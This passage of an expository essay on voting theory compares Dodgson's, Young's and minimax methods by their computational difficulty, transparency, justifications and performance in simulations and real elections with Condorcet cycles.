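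Modern software can often solve the whole-number versions too. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) uses a standard solver to find Dodgson winners in elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters, and reports running times in seconds.

Another exact method works well when X needs few swaps. Nadja Betzler and her co-authors go through the ballots one at a time, keeping a table of the fewest swaps required to give X each combination of the votes it needs. The running time roughly doubles with each extra swap, so the method is manageable for a committee where X needs ten swaps but impractical for a city where X needs hundreds.

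### Approximate answers

When exact methods are too slow, a greedy method can estimate the swap count. At each step it makes the move that takes the fewest swaps per useful vote. In the handbook chapter's example, which has three voters and eleven candidates, candidate X needs two more votes against B and one more against C, and already beats the eight minor candidates.

| Voter | Candidates above X, from the top |
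|---|---|
| 1 | B, two minor candidates, C, one minor candidate |
| 2 | B, two minor candidates |
| 3 | C, B, three minor candidates |

The method first raises X past C on ballot 1, which takes two swaps. It then raises X to the top of ballot 2 with three swaps and past B on ballot 3 with four, for a total of nine. Raising X to the top of ballots 1 and 2 would have taken only eight. The first move took few swaps, but it was a mistake because X had to pass B on ballot 1 or 3 anyway and could have passed C on the same ballot.

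In *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* (2012), Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues prove that this method never overstates the swap count by more than a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of candidates. The factor is about 1.8 with four candidates and 2.8 with ten, and grows with the logarithm of m. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a factor below about half of this one unless every problem in NP has a nearly fast solution.

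Small errors can still change the winner. Under a method that is accurate to within a factor of two, candidates with true counts of 10, 11 and 12 could receive estimates of 18, 16 and 14, and the candidate with the highest true count would win. An approximation is therefore a different voting rule. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can always tell the only Dodgson winner from a candidate near the bottom of the Dodgson ranking. This has been proposed as an explanation for the sharp conflicts that Ratliff and Klamler found between Dodgson's method and simpler rules.

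Young's method is worse in this respect. In the nine-voter election, removing ballots could never make B the strict Condorcet winner. Telling whether a candidate is in this position is NP-hard in general, so no fast method can estimate the strict deletion count to within any factor.

The outlook is better for changed ballots. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, show that choosing ballots greedily can make a candidate the Condorcet winner. The number of changes is at most 1 + 3 log₂ m plus three times a term for the size of the candidate's defeats. The margins therefore give at least a rough idea of how many ballots must change.

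### When the easy method works

*Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* (Homan and Hemaspaandra, 2005) studies an even simpler procedure. It goes through the ballots once, and on each ballot it swaps X with the candidate directly above if X is not yet beating that candidate. If X ends up as the Condorcet winner, every swap gained a vote that X needed, so the number of swaps equals the total votes X needed against all rivals and must be the true swap count. Otherwise the procedure reports that the count is uncertain.

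If all possible sets of ballots are equally likely, the chance that the algorithm can't give a definite answer for at least one candidate is below 2(m² − m)e^(−n/(8m²)), where m is the number of candidates and n is the number of voters. With four candidates and 1,000 voters, this bound is just under 1%. With four candidates and 100 voters, it is above 1, so it is not useful.

Real voters don't rank candidates at random, and patterns in their ballots can make the procedure fail. In Darlington's election with 25 voters, F is directly above A on all fifteen ballots that rank A below C. After three swaps A beats F, and the procedure never reaches C, D or E. It therefore leaves A's result uncertain, even though A's swap count is exactly the sum of its requirements.

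The counts are also easy to compute when preferences are single-peaked, the left-to-right pattern that Duncan Black studied. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, give a fast way to find any candidate's swap count in this case. Its use is limited because single-peaked preferences rule out Condorcet cycles, so with an odd number of voters there is always a Condorcet winner, and the counts aren't needed to find it (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*).

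### Can citizens check the result?

Darlington argues that the difficulty of Dodgson's and Young's methods creates a political problem, because ordinary citizens could not check the computer program and would have to trust its result. Minimax needs a program only to count how many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate. Even a small town would have people who could check that program, and almost anyone could do the remaining arithmetic by hand.

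He adds that an outsider could not check a Dodgson or Young result without seeing every ballot, which would endanger privacy. His example comes from Lee Naish, who reported in 2013 that the Italian mafia appeared to have exploited published ballots. A gang can order a voter to rank its candidate first, followed by a sequence of other candidates that no sincere voter would choose. The gang can then identify the voter's ballot by that sequence when officials publish the ballots.

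How serious this is depends on the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Head-to-head contests | Possible rankings | Rankings with the gang's candidate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | 362,880 |

With four candidates, a gang can assign only six signatures, and most of those signatures would probably appear in a polling place with several hundred voters even without the gang. Officials could publish 24 totals, one for each ranking, and anyone with a laptop could recompute all the counts. With ten candidates, a gang could give every voter in a city district a different signature.

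Darlington also overstates how much an outsider needs to see under Dodgson's method. Suppose officials published a second table showing how many ballots rank each candidate directly above each other candidate. Only one candidate can be directly above X on any ballot, so the ballots that help X against different rivals never overlap. If there are enough of them to meet X's requirement against each rival, X's swap count equals the sum of those requirements. No other candidate's swap count can be lower than the sum of their own requirements, so if X's sum is the lowest, the two tables prove that X has won.

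In the nine-voter election, the two tables confirm the tie between B, C and D. They don't determine the winner of Fishburn's 43-voter election, where A needs three swaps and C's requirements add up to only two. C needs four swaps, but outsiders can't tell that without more information about the ballots.

Under minimax, it is NP-hard to compute exactly how many voters would have to change their ballots to overturn the result, but Hillebrand and colleagues recount a simple estimate. The number is at least a quarter of the gap between the winner's largest defeat and the runner-up's, and at most one more than half the gap. In Darlington's mayoral election with 605 voters, D's largest defeat is by 1 vote and the runner-up's is by 201, so overturning D's victory would take between 50 and 101 voters. Officials can calculate this range from the margins when deciding whether an error could have changed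 the winner.

These difficulties would not arise in most public elections. The table of contests is enough to prove the result under all four rules if there is a Condorcet winner, or if there are three candidates and an odd number of voters. The rules differ in transparency only when there is a cycle and at least four candidates, or when ties matter. Such elections are rare, but losers are most likely to challenge them, because a majority will have preferred some other candidate to the winner. With four or five candidates, computing time is no reason to reject any of these rules, though minimax is still the easiest to explain at a recount. An organisation choosing among a hundred proposals has much stronger reasons to prefer minimax.

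## Why should the candidate who needs the fewest changes win?

Darlington bases much of his case for counting changes on the village's mayoral election with 605 voters. A, B and C each favour a different site for the park, while D says the choice needs more study. About half of each site's supporters find this reasonable and rank D first. The others want a prompt decision and rank D last.

| Number of voters | Ballot |
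|---|---|
| 101 | ABCD |
| 101 | DABC |
| 101 | BCAD |
| 101 | DBCA |
| 101 | CABD |
| 100 | DCAB |

D loses every contest, but only by 303 to 302, so D needs one changed ballot. A, B and C each lose once, by just over 200 votes, and need 101, 101 and 102 changed ballots respectively. We can make this gap as wide as we like by adding voters. With 1,000 more in each of the six groups, A, B and C each need 1,000 more changed ballots, while D still needs one.

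In his 2018 paper, Darlington turns the example into a general criterion, which he calls sensitivity to differences in vote changes. Suppose that X is the Condorcet winner, or would be if one voter moved X to the top, and that every other candidate needs at least k such changes. A rule meets the criterion if X is certain to win once k is large enough. He finds that only three of the 17 rules he reviews meet it: minimax, Dodgson's method and Young's method. Plurality also elects D, who has 302 first places, but it fails in other elections. Suppose that in an electorate of ten million, the leftmost 33% of voters choose A, the next 33% choose B and the rightmost 34% choose C. C wins under plurality, although B would beat either rival by over three million votes.

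Darlington is right about minimax and Dodgson's method, and the voter replacement rule meets the criterion by definition. Under these three rules and Young's original method, X wins as soon as k is larger than the number of X's rivals, but X can lose under the strict version of Young's method however large k is. For example, X loses if we enlarge the earlier 21-ballot election to 2,001 PXRQ ballots, 2,001 QXRP, 1,000 RPXQ and 1,001 RQXP. X still needs only one changed ballot and P, Q and R now need 1,001 each, but removing ballots can never make X the strict Condorcet winner.

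The criterion only describes what a rule does. There are several arguments for why a rule ought to elect the candidate who needs the fewest changes, but they do not all support the same way of counting those changes.

### From no changes to one

Anyone who accepts Condorcet consistency already agrees that a candidate who needs no changes should win. Darlington also thinks it would be very odd to choose the winner by the number of changes in that case but ignore the number when one candidate needs a single change and all the others need thousands. If both premises are true, D should win.

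The second premise assumes that the value of being a Condorcet winner comes in degrees, and it may not. One reason for electing a Condorcet winner is that no majority prefers another candidate. D does not "nearly" have this property, since a majority prefers each of the other three to D, and losing every contest is a serious objection in its own right. But A, B and C lack the property too, so the choice has to rest on something else, and how narrowly each candidate misses is an obvious thing to consider.

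So the number of changes should carry some weight, but it doesn't follow that it should be the only factor. Darlington concedes that if A needed 99 changes and B needed 100, other factors might favour B. The argument therefore supports his criterion, which covers only extreme cases, but gives little guidance about other cases.

It also doesn't help us choose between the four counts, since D needs by far the fewest changes under all of them. The same reasoning could even support Copeland's rule, which counts contests instead of voters and puts D last. Darlington replies that people judge closeness by counting voters, not candidates. Suppose ten candidates run and the top two get 2,000 and 1,000 votes. The winner finished ahead of nine candidates and the runner-up ahead of eight, but nobody would call the race close for that reason.

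### Sick children and flat tyres

In a large election, some people vote almost at random, some change their minds soon afterwards, and some miss the vote because of a sick child or a flat tyre. Darlington finds it bizarre that D should lose because of one or two such accidents when thousands of voters would have to change their ballots to make anyone else the Condorcet winner.

No rule can satisfy that premise completely. Suppose some of D's supporters move D from first place to last. Under minimax, D still wins after 99 such changes, ties with A and B after 100, and loses after 101. A single flat tyre could then matter just as much. Minimax only moves the point at which one vote can change the result, from where D is one vote short of beating everyone to where D needs as many changes as A and B.

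This is still an improvement. The tipping point has to lie somewhere, and an accident does less harm when it decides between candidates about equally close to being Condorcet winners than when it defeats a candidate who is far closer than the rest.

A flat tyre is about as likely to have kept away a voter who ranks D last as one who ranks D first. The argument therefore shows only that D is the one candidate who could have lost a Condorcet victory through a few accidents, not that D was really the majority's choice.

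The appropriate count depends on the kind of accident. If some voters stayed at home, ballots are missing, and the addition count fits. If voters filled in their ballots carelessly, the changed-ballot count or the swap count fits. Two more ballots with D first would have made D the Condorcet winner, but one would not have been enough, since it gives three ties.

### A winner hidden by the cycle

Darlington makes a bolder argument that when there is a cycle, there is often a "true winner" who would have been the Condorcet winner if nothing had distorted the ballots. He lists four possible distortions: careless or misinformed voters, chance differences in turnout, opinions that fluctuate from day to day, and opinions spread unevenly around the centre. He relies on Charles Plott's 1967 theorem. If voters' positions are symmetric about a centre and voters prefer candidates closer to themselves,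 the candidate nearer the centre wins every contest, so there can be no cycle. A cycle is then a sign of distortion, and if distortions are usually small, the true winner is probably the candidate who needs the smallest change.

Darlington works this out for chance differences in turnout with a likelihood method he calls constrained multinomial optimization. He treats the ballots as a random sample from a larger population. For each candidate, he considers only populations in which that candidate loses no contest, and finds the one most likely to have produced the ballots. He then divides the probability of drawing the ballots from that population by the probability of drawing them from a population with the same proportions as the ballots. This likelihood ratio lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest ratio wins.

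In the village, A loses only to C, with 202 voters preferring A and 403 preferring C. To find the best population for A, we scale up the two groups that prefer A until they make up half the population, and scale down the other four groups to fill the other half. A also beats B and D in this population, so the calculation can stop there. A's likelihood ratio is

(302.5 ÷ 202)²⁰² × (302.5 ÷ 403)⁴⁰³,

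which is less than 1 in 600 trillion. B has the same ratio and C a lower one. For D, the numbers 302 and 303 replace 202 and 403, and the ratio is 0.9992.

These figures are less decisive than they look. The 0.9992 means that a population in which D ties every contest fits the ballots almost as well as any population can, not that D has a 0.9992 probability of being the true winner. A population in which D narrowly loses all three contests fits slightly better. The method therefore favours D only if we already believe that a true winner exists. That is doubtful in the village, where the cycle over the park arises from three groups with different hobbies and Darlington himself treats it as genuine rather than a distortion.

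The method also assumes that voters decide independently, which Darlington calls questionable. If the villagers came in groups of ten who always voted alike, the 605 ballots would provide only as much evidence as about 60 independent ones, and A's ratio would rise to about 1 in 30. D would still be well ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

If a candidate has only one defeat, the ratio depends only on the size of that defeat, so the likelihood method usually agrees with minimax, as it did in nearly all of Darlington's simulations. The two methods can disagree when a candidate has several defeats. In the earlier election with six ballots each of PQXR, RPXQ and QRXP, plus one XPQR and one XRQP, minimax elects X. But X can tie or beat all three rivals only if at least a quarter of the population ranks X first, and only a tenth of the ballots do. X's ratio is 0.23, compared with 0.40 for each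 of the others, so the likelihood method agrees with the changed-ballot count in putting X last.

### How often do voters err?

Elkind and colleagues explain that Condorcet supposed one choice is objectively best and voters disagree only because some misjudge which it is. In 1988, Young re-examined this theory and argued that the candidate most likely to be best is not always the Condorcet winner. Which candidate is most likely to be best depends on how often voters err. If they do little better than chance, it is the winner under Borda's method.

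Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA. A is the Condorcet winner, but Borda's method elects B by 7 points to 6. Each ballot contains three judgements about pairs of candidates, so the five ballots contain 15.

| Possible correct ranking | Judgements that agree with it |
|---|---|
| ABC | 11 |
| BAC | 10 |
| BCA | 9 |
| ACB | 6 |
| CAB | 5 |
| CBA | 4 |

Suppose that all six rankings are initially equally likely, and that each judgement is independently correct with probability p. Each extra judgement that agrees with a ranking multiplies that ranking's probability by p/(1 − p). If p is close to 1, this factor is very large, so ABC is more likely than all the other rankings combined, and A is probably the best candidate. If p is only just above a half, the factor is close to 1, and the candidate most likely to be best is the one whose first-place rankings agree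 with the most judgements on average. The two rankings with B first agree with an average of 9.5 judgements and the two with A first with 8.5, so B is more likely to be best.

The candidate most likely to be the best changes from B to A when p, the probability that a voter is right, rises above about 59%. If voters are right 55% of the time, B is the best candidate with probability 44% and A with probability 40%. If they are right 70% of the time, the probabilities are 62% for A and 37% for B.

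In the village election, D is the candidate least likely to be best for any p above a half. When p is 60%, the probabilities are about 36% each for A and B, 16% for C and 12% for D. The likelihood method gave almost the opposite answer from the same ballots because it estimates which candidate a larger population might prefer, rather than which is objectively best.

Darlington could reply that this model doesn't fit the village. He objects to Kemeny's rule, which finds the most probable ranking on Condorcet's assumptions, because it depends on all voters having the same goal. Bird lovers and sports players have different goals, and neither group is mistaken about where it would like the park. The reply is weaker for a committee whose members all want the best applicant for a post. Such a committee should first ask how reliable its members are, and the answer may be a reason to choose someone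 other than the candidate who needs the fewest changes.

### The largest protest

If a cycle is genuine, there may be no true winner to find. Darlington therefore considers what might happen after the winner, X, is announced. He imagines a protest group forming in support of each candidate who beat X. These groups oppose one another as well as X, so he focuses on the size of the largest one and concludes that the best rule keeps it as small as possible.

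This supports only minimax, although he thinks it supports minimax "or some other minimum-change system". With n voters, the largest group has (n + d)/2 members, where d is X's largest defeat. The candidate whose largest defeat is smallest therefore faces the smallest group, and each of the other counts sometimes elects someone who faces a larger one.

| Election | Rule and winner | Largest group against that winner | Largest group against the minimax winner |
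|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ballots | Dodgson: B, C and D tie | 6 | 5 (A) |
| 20 ballots | Voter replacement: P, Q and R tie | 13 | 12 (X) |
| 29 ballots | Young: P | 18 | 16 (X) |

In the village, D would face 303 opponents who agreed on a replacement, while A or B would face 403 and C would face 404. D has the advantage, but it is much smaller than comparing 1 changed ballot with 101 suggests.

The argument is weak because it assumes that the groups stay separate. The three groups against D are the same 303 people, who all rank D last. They disagree about who should replace D, but they could still campaign together to remove D. In any election, everyone whose favourite lost would have preferred somebody else to the winner. If all these voters could unite, electing the candidate with the most first places would minimise the protest. In the village this would also elect D, but the rule would be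 plurality rather than fewest changes.

### Opinions after the election

A winner who does not beat every rival head-to-head may come to do so later. Darlington points out that people may change their minds over weeks or months, and that pollsters could report head-to-head contests once voters were used to ranked ballots. If D took office and a few villagers changed their minds in D's favour, the polls would show D as the Condorcet winner, and people would be more satisfied with the result even if their own favourite had lost. A winner who wanted to be re-elected could also change policies or allies to become the Condorcet winner, which would be easiest for the candidate who needed the fewest changes. Darlington compares these arguments to one in Young's 1977 article (p. 350).

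But the changes a candidate needs may be unlikely even if they are few. Opinion could also move away from D, and the winner's decisions will influence it. D appeals to half of each camp because D has not chosen a site. Once D chooses one, two of the three camps may well be disappointed.

If the electorate stays the same and only opinions change, the natural measures are changed ballots and swaps, not additions and deletions. Swaps seem better if opinions usually change in small steps.

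But Darlington considers swaps the weakest acceptable measure, because they don't reflect how similar the candidates are. Changing ABCD to either DABC or CBAD takes three swaps. If A, B and C are all very liberal and D is very conservative, the first change means the voter has switched sides, while the second means almost nothing. He knows of no proposed rule that measures such similarities in general, and thinks trying to do so would be completely impractical. Counting changed ballots doesn't solve the problem either, since each of these changes would count as one.

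### Nearness to a consensus

Another approach starts with elections whose winner is beyond dispute. Meskanen and Nurmi (2006), in *Distance from Consensus*, study voting methods that minimise the distance between the actual ballots and a consensus. Elkind and colleagues trace this approach to papers by Nitzan in 1981, Baigent in 1987, and Meskanen and Nurmi. On this view, the ballots are an imperfect approximation to a consensus, so the winner should be whoever wins in the nearest consensus. If having a Condorcet winner counts as a consensus, the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner should win.

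That condition matters because societies have used different kinds of consensus. Elkind and colleagues describe four, and these give different winners in the village.

| What counts as a consensus | Winner by changed ballots | Winner by swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All voters give the same ranking | Four-way tie | A and B tie |
| All voters rank the same candidate first | D | B |
| More than half rank the same candidate first | D | D |
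| There is a Condorcet winner | D | D |

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) matches four of these combinations to the plurality, Borda, Kemeny and Dodgson rules. Each rule elects the candidate closest to a consensus, so closeness alone is no reason to prefer D.

A supporter of D has to explain why the goal should be a Condorcet winner rather than unanimity. Elkind and colleagues suggest that a Condorcet winner is an acceptable compromise between voters' preferences. That is often true, but D would be an odd compromise, since every voter ranks D either first or last. Moving D to the top of one ballot would make D the Condorcet winner, but every voter would still rank D first or last.

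The measure of distance needs a justification too, because any Condorcet-consistent rule elects the closest candidate under some measure. This is Campbell and Nitzan's theorem, and a proof by Elkind and colleagues shows how artificial the measure can be. Suppose a rule elects C in the village. We link every election that has a Condorcet winner to all the elections of the same size in which the rule elects that candidate, and define distance as the number of links on the shortest path. The village is then one link away from elections in which C is the Condorcet winner, and at least two links away from elections in which anyone else is. So C is closest, but only because we used the rule's own results to define the distance.

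*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) makes a similar objection to a measure that compares the outcomes of elections instead of the elections themselves. According to *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016), the main interest is in finding natural consensuses and distances that are practical to compute.

Elkind and colleagues prefer distances that compare ballots voter by voter, such as changed ballots and swaps, because these respond smoothly to changes in opinion. Additions and deletions do not qualify because they change the set of voters. In 2010, Elkind and colleagues left open whether some other distance of this kind could produce minimax or Young's method. By their standard, the argument from consensus supports the voter replacement rule and Dodgson's method more directly than it supports minimax.

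## Does counting changes pick better winners in simulations and real elections?

The number of changes matters only when there is no Condorcet winner, which hardly ever happens in public elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked nearly 2,000 real elections and more than 22,000 online polls.

| Source | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
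| Scotland, local councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia, state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

Fewer than 1% of the elections in the first three rows lacked a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that instant runoff almost always elected the Condorcet winner, so switching to a Condorcet-consistent rule would seldom have changed the result.

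Small groups with many options have more reason to care how a method chooses when there is no Condorcet winner. The online polls that did have one averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Some of the other 5,884 polls probably had ties instead of cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) describes another varied collection, in which 86% of the elections have a strict Condorcet winner and 8% have only a weak one. In the remaining 6%, every candidate loses at least one contest. That share is 35% for rankings of cities.

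Cycles seem to be rarest in national elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries and converted people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

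### Two real cycles

In *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, McCune and McCune (2021) describe what they believe is the first documented cycle in an American political election. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab. The table leaves out two weaker candidates, who each lost to all three by more than 2,000 votes.

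| Candidate | Only defeat | Margin | Changed ballots or swaps | Removed or added ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 4,056–4,037, to Worlobah | 19 | 10 | 20 |
| Worlobah | 3,708–3,635, to Gordon | 73 | 37 | 74 |
| Gordon | 4,324–4,098, to Arab | 226 | 114 | 227 |

All four counts elect Arab, as does Borda's method. Instant runoff eliminated Gordon and then elected Worlobah over Arab by 19 votes. According to the City of Minneapolis' *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results* (2021), Arab requested a recount, which covered only the final round.

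Arab's lead under minimax is also small. If 14 voters had ranked Worlobah first instead of third, Worlobah's margin of defeat would have shrunk to 45 votes and Arab's would have grown to 47.

Many voters ranked only one or two candidates, so the minimax winner can depend on how we measure a candidate's largest defeat. Electowiki's *2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 city council election* names Arab as the minimax winner, but Todd and Volić list Worlobah. Both can be right, because Arab wins if we measure a defeat by its margin, and Worlobah wins if we measure it by the number of votes for the opponent. Only 3,708 people voted for Gordon over Worlobah, while 4,056 voted for Worlobah over Arab. Gordon's number is low partly because 1,572 of Arab's supporters ranked nobody else. If 349 of them had put Gordon second, Arab would have won on both measures. Only the margin corresponds to a number of changes,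 so a minimum-change rule has to elect Arab.

The same thing seems to have happened in a 2022 council election in Aberdeenshire, Scotland. Each of the three leading candidates lost one head-to-head contest. Moray Grant lost by about 9 votes, Hazel Smith by 14 and Sam Payne by 70. Grant therefore needs the fewest changes, but Todd and Volić list Payne as the minimax winner.

The other American cycle occurred in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson lost to Pecolia Manigo by 46 votes and needed 24 changed ballots. Nick Resnick lost to Hutchinson by 299 and needed 150, while Manigo lost to Resnick by 557 and needed 279. Hutchinson, who needed the fewest, also won under instant runoff, after officials corrected a counting error that had first given the seat to Resnick.

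### Voters and candidates as points

Real ballots can show which candidate needs the fewest vote changes, but not whether that candidate was the best choice. Simulations avoid this problem by defining "best" in advance. In a spatial model, each voter and candidate is a point, and each axis represents a political issue. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest, and the best candidate is the one with the smallest average distance from the voters.

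Darlington gives an example with three voters and two issues. Candidate A is at (1, 4), B at (5, 5) and C at (6, 1), and the voters are at (2, 2), (3, 6) and (7, 3).

| Candidate | Distance from voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.24 | 2.83 | 6.08 | 3.72 |
| B | 4.24 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| C | 4.12 | 5.83 | 2.24 | 4.06 |

The ballots are ACB, BAC and CBA, which form a cycle. B is the best candidate by this measure, but the ballots are symmetric, so no rule that treats candidates alike could single out B. A simulation can only test how often a rule picks well from incomplete information.

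In his main simulations, Darlington placed ten candidates and either 100 or 1,000 voters at random, drawing both from the same two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. He kept elections with and without a Condorcet winner apart, and discarded any in which one of the rules produced a tie. Whenever minimax and a rival rule chose different candidates, he recorded which choice was better. These are some of his results for elections without a Condorcet winner:

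| Rival rule | How it chooses in a cycle | Minimax better, 100 voters | Minimax better, 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | Compares chains of majorities | 51% | 54% |
| Black | Uses Borda's method | 54% | 62% |
| Nanson | Repeatedly drops candidates with low Borda scores | 64% | 64% |
| Majority judgment | Elects the candidate with the highest median rating | 64% | 61% |
| Condorcet-Hare | Uses instant runoff | 80% | 76% |
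| Plurality | Counts first places | 86% | 83% |

With 1,000 voters, minimax did better in at least 60% of its disagreements with each of ten rival methods, and roughly tied with Schulze. Darlington attributes these results to minimax-TD, his own variant, but he tested a version that was not restricted to the Smith set.

His 2023 article also gives a figure of 98% or more against plurality, plurality with a runoff, and instant runoff. That figure comes from elections with a Condorcet winner, where minimax and every other Condorcet-consistent rule elect the same candidate. It is evidence for electing Condorcet winners, but not for counting changes when no Condorcet winner exists.

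The percentages also don't measure how much better the winner was. A candidate who is slightly closer to the voters counts as much as one who is much closer. Darlington chose this scoring, and the large number of candidates, to make differences between rules easier to detect.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated cycles are all accidents of sampling. Darlington's distribution of voters has the same shape in every direction. In an unlimited population of such voters, Plott's theorem applies, so the candidate nearest the centre beats everyone and is also the best by average distance. Cycles can arise only because 1,000 voters are an uneven sample of that population. The simulations therefore support minimax when a cycle hides a true winner, but they don't show what to do when the cycle is genuine, as in the village.

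Average distance is also a disputable way to judge winners, because it lets one voter's large loss outweigh several voters' small gains, which majority rule does not. When Borda's method chose someone other than the Condorcet winner, its choice was better by this measure in 30% of cases with 100 voters and 13% with 1,000. Someone who cares only about average distance therefore has no reason to insist on Condorcet consistency. Darlington also deliberately left candidates' honesty and competence out of the model, because large differences in quality make cycles less likely and he wanted cycles to study.

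### The tie with Schulze and ranked pairs

Minimax and Schulze chose different winners in only 46 of the 10,000 elections with 1,000 voters. Minimax did better in 25 of those 46, about what we would expect by chance. By contrast, pairs of the other ten rules disagreed in 7,133 elections on average.

In a separate comparison with six candidates and 1,001 voters, minimax and ranked pairs elected different candidates in 16 of a million simulated elections, and minimax did better in 13 of those. If each rule were equally likely to do better, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifty, so this is slight evidence for minimax. Most of the elections probably had a Condorcet winner, whom both rules always elect.

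Neither ranked pairs nor Schulze is designed to minimise the vote changes the winner needs. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Schulze compares the strongest chain of majorities from one candidate to another with the strongest chain back, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. In the nine-voter election from the first section, neither method elects A, who needs the fewest ballots changed, removed or added.

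The tie is therefore no argument for counting changes in particular. It isn't quite an argument for using margins in general either, because the rules of Black and Nanson did worse, and they use Borda scores, which are also sums of margins. Minimax, Schulze and ranked pairs all tend to overrule small majorities before large ones. In a three-candidate cycle, all three overrule the smallest majority, as Condorcet advised.

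Darlington suggests that these rules and his likelihood method may be about as accurate as any reasonable rule can be, because they picked nearly the same winners despite being based on different reasoning. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the rules did not all favor large majorities.

He prefers minimax to Schulze's method mainly because it is simpler and produces fewer ties. He also says minimax-TD meets two criteria that Schulze's method violates. Schulze (2023), in *Comment on "The case for minimax-TD"*, replied that minimax-TD violates both too.

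Darlington claims an advantage for his variant that is easy to check. Under ordinary minimax, a new ballot that ranks the winner first can never make that candidate lose, but it can if we restrict minimax to the Smith set. Suppose that nine of 19 voters rank A first and the other ten rank A last. Seven of the 19 rank the remaining candidates BCD, six rank them CDB and six DBC. B, C and D form the Smith set, and B wins because its largest defeat is by 5 votes, against 7 for C and D. If one more voter votes BACD, A ties with C and D and so enters the Smith set. A's largest defeat is now by 2 votes and B's is by 4, so A wins instead of B, the new voter's first choice.

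### How often the four counts agree

Darlington left Dodgson's and Young's methods out of his simulations because they were too hard to compute, so he tested only one of the four counts. This may matter little for two of the others, the voter replacement rule and Young's method. Suppose that minimax elects X alone, that X's largest defeat is by d votes, and that more than d voters rank X last. Moving X to the top of one of those ballots, or removing the ballot, helps X against every rival at once. X can therefore become the strict Condorcet winner with only d + 1 removals, or with only as many changed ballots as it needs to reverse its largest defeat. Every other candidate has a larger defeat and needs more removals and more changed ballots, so both rules must elect X too.

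Large elections should usually pass this test. In Minneapolis, 2,475 voters ranked Arab below both Gordon and Worlobah, and Arab's only head-to-head loss was by 19 votes. The two elections in which these three rules disagreed were artificial, with 20 and 29 ballots, and no voter ranked X last.

Dodgson's method can still differ, because one swap helps in only one contest. McCabe-Dansted (2006), in *Approximability and Computational Feasibility of Dodgson's Rule*, studied elections in which every ranking is equally likely on each ballot. As the number of voters grows, the probability that Tideman's simpler rule elects the Dodgson winner approaches 100%. For example, with five candidates and 1,000 voters, each rival is directly above X on about 200 ballots, while X usually needs at most a few dozen votes to reverse a defeat. X can gain those votes without passing any other candidates, so the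 swap count depends almost entirely on the sum of X's defeats.

Minimax does not approach Dodgson's method in this way, because with four or more candidates, the one whose defeats add up to the smallest total can differ from the one whose worst defeat is smallest, however many people vote.

Darlington compared minimax with Tideman's rule, which is the closest thing to a test of added ballots against swaps. He started with elections that had a Condorcet winner, then hid that candidate by sampling the voters or by making them misjudge the candidates' positions. When only one of the two rules found the hidden winner, it was minimax at least 96% of the time. This strongly favors minimax, but only if the aim is to recover a Condorcet winner who really exists.

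### Accuracy and strategic voting

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman made 126,637 three-candidate elections from German polls that have asked voters to rate leading politicians since 1977. They defined the best winner as the candidate with the highest total rating. They also checked whether any group of voters could get a result they all preferred by voting insincerely.

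| Rule | Elects the best candidate | No group can gain by insincere voting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 95.19% | 84.61% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.16% | 98.04% |
| Instant runoff | 94.45% | 98.04% |
| Borda | 95.42% | 62.26% |
| Plurality | 90.27% | 77.49% |
| Range voting | 100% | 18.14% |

With three candidates and no ties, all four counts elect the minimax winner, so the first row applies to each of them. (Range voting scores 100% because it adds up the same ratings that define the best candidate.)

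Minimax beats Condorcet-Hare on accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, or about 40 elections out of 126,637. Darlington found a much larger advantage for minimax, 76% to 24%, but he looked only at cycles in which the two rules disagreed. Cycles are so rare in the German data that choosing well in them barely affects overall accuracy.

The difference in resistance to strategy is far larger. Some group could profit from insincere voting in about 15% of the elections under minimax, compared with 2% under Condorcet-Hare. These figures measure how often a successful scheme exists, assuming its members know everyone else's ballot and nobody retaliates, but not how often people would try one.

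Darlington's example of such a scheme has 15 voters, of whom six prefer ABC, five BAC, two CAB and two CBA. A is the Condorcet winner. If the five BAC voters vote BCA instead, A loses to C by 3, C loses to B by 7, and B loses to A by 1. B then needs the fewest changes and wins. All five must take part, because with only four, A and B tie. Unlike under Dodgson's method, minor candidates can't make each insincere ballot count for more, because one voter can change a margin by at most two.

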